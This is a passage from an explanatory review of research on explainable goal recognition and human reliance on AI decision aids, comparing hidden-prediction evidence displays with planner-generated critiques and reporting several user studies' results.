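Hiding the prediction accounts for almost all of the reduction in overreliance, from 74% to 54%. Adding evidence about the other price ranges hardly changed overreliance but reduced underreliance from 41% to 24%. People seem to need that evidence to make good use of a system that doesn't give them its answer.

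Compared with showing the system's prediction, hiding it and showing evidence about every price range reduced overreliance by about 21 percentage points and increased underreliance by about 7. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, hiding the prediction helps overall only when the system is wrong more than about a quarter of the time. This rough estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate system, which they might not. Still, hiding the prediction looks better with a recogniser that is wrong half the time than it would with a good one.

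Le and colleagues also found a case of what they call deceptive evidence. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price, and strong evidence counted against a high one. Everyone chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Experts working under time pressure may be better off with a recommendation. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 medical providers to make urgent treatment decisions about simulated injured children. Participants were more likely to decide correctly when AI gave them both a summary of the patient's information and a recommendation than when they had no AI support. The summary alone was not significantly better than no support, or significantly worse than the summary with a recommendation. The recommendation came at the end of each case, when many participants had already formed an opinion, so they could use it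 as a check.

### Criticising the prediction

Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation for a recogniser's answer. An Impact explanation gives the most likely goals and the observations that raised their probabilities most. A Critique explanation also gives this information, but adds any evidence that doesn't fit the prediction.

The method estimates a range for the top goal's probability from how the probabilities have varied during the observations, then includes any other goal whose probability reaches the bottom of that range. In the rover example, mission 2 has a probability of 23.7% and a range of 22.2% to 24.4%, so the method includes mission 6, at 22.5%, but not mission 1, at 18.4%.

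A planner and a separate model of the domain generate the critique. The idea is that every action should bring the rovers closer to something their mission requires, so the method checks whether each observed action met a requirement or made one easier to meet, and which missions have that requirement.

| What the rovers did | Requirement it serves | Missions with that requirement |
|---|---|---|
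| Sampled rock at waypoint 2 and sent the data | Rock data from waypoint 2 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |
| Moved to waypoint 5 | Soil data from waypoint 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Sampled soil at waypoint 2 and sent the data | Soil data from waypoint 2 | All six |
| Dropped the sample and moved to waypoint 3 | Soil data from waypoint 3 or 7 | 1, 3, 4, 5 |

Only missions 1 and 4 appear in every row, but the recogniser predicted missions 2 and 6. The critique shows users that neither predicted mission explains the move to waypoint 3, and that missions 1 and 4 fit all the observations.

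Unlike hypothesis-driven XGR, a critique of this kind can reveal a problem that the recogniser's own probabilities don't show. It is in effect the output of a second, simpler recogniser. It may be wrong, because a rover can make an unnecessary trip, just as a ship's captain can take a detour.

### Did people change their minds?

The user study had 141 participants. One group saw only Impact explanations, another only Critique explanations, and a third an Impact explanation followed by a Critique explanation. Everyone judged three scenarios, in which the recogniser's top two missions were both right, one right and one wrong, or both wrong. They rated how likely each mission was on a scale from 1 to 7, first on their own, then after seeing the prediction, and again after each explanation.

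The table gives the average rating of the missions that were actually correct, first with only the prediction and then with the critique:

| Recogniser's top two missions | Group that saw only critiques | Group that saw both explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5.09 to 5.56 (p = 0.02) | 5.43 to 5.80 (p = 0.01) |
| One right | 4.60 to 4.98 (p = 0.095) | 4.90 to 5.26 (p = 0.04) |
| Both wrong | 4.23 to 4.23 (not significant) | 4.61 to 4.79 (not significant) |

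Critiques raised people's confidence in correct missions when the recogniser was at least partly right, but did not significantly raise it when the recogniser was completely wrong. In no scenario did critiques significantly lower confidence in wrong missions or change how closely people's rankings matched the recogniser's. Impact explanations had no significant effect on any of these measures.

When both predictions were right, the critique added only one sentence to the Impact explanation, saying that all the observations fitted the predicted missions. People therefore responded to the critique when it supported the predictions but not when it criticised them.

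People who saw both explanations still liked the critiques. When the recogniser was completely wrong, they rated the critique 5.52 out of 7 for completeness, compared with 3.56 for the Impact explanation. They also rated it higher for helping them judge when to trust the AI (5.19 compared with 4.54), although it had not made them measurably less inclined to follow the AI's wrong predictions. The critiques also scored higher on the other ratings, except for irrelevant or misleading information, where the two were about equal. These differences were significant when the recogniser was partly or completely wrong, but not when it was right. Among people who saw only one kind of explanation, the two kinds received much more similar ratings.

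Da Silva Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the critiques may not have been critical enough, or that the participants, recruited online, may not have been engaged enough. The critique's wording supports the first suggestion. It opens with the recogniser's prediction and later introduces the problem with "Even though Missions #2 and #6 are the most likely missions", so users read that the prediction is correct in the same sentence that gives them a reason to doubt it.

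### Why one approach reduced overreliance and the other did not

| | Hypothesis-driven XGR | Critique explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's answer | Hidden | Shown first |
| Source of contrary evidence | The recogniser's probabilities | A separate planner |
| When people saw the evidence | Before making a judgement | After rating every mission at least twice |
| Comparison | Two versions of XGR | The prediction alone, or an Impact explanation |
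| Effect when the recogniser was wrong | Less overreliance on destinations | No significant change |

The results most likely differ because one method hid the answer and the other showed it. In the house-price experiment, hiding the prediction reduced overreliance even when the evidence stayed the same. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) also supports this explanation. On questions the AI got wrong, people made more mistakes if they saw its suggestion than if they worked without AI, whether the suggestion came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text.

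Benk and Miller (2026) tested the difference more directly in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, some could explore evidence without a recommendation, and some had both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives.

People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present than people without AI did. Being able to explore alternatives as well did not undo this effect. People who explored evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as those without AI.

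Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so this doesn't mean that recommendations made people's decisions worse. A lower threshold leads to more false alarms but fewer misses, which for a patrol could mean stopping more innocent vessels and overlooking fewer illegal ones. Exploring evidence without a recommendation also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

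The timing of the critiques may have mattered too. Participants had already rated the missions after seeing the recogniser's prediction, so accepting a critique meant changing a rating they had just given. The rover task, with its six missions, was also harder to follow than a line on a map.

None of these experiments tested the planner's critique without the recogniser's answer. An officer could first choose a goal, then see which of the vessel's movements that goal doesn't explain. The officer could then see the recogniser's inference, as a check on their own judgement.

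Letting the officer correct the evidence might also help. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking hypotheses and evidence in a network of supporting and opposing arguments. Users could change the weight of an argument and see how the ranking of the hypotheses changed. An officer who knew that the channel to a port was closed could give less weight to the fact that a vessel had sailed past the port. But a ranking also shows users which hypothesis the system favours, which may bring back some of the influence that evaluative AI is meant to remove.
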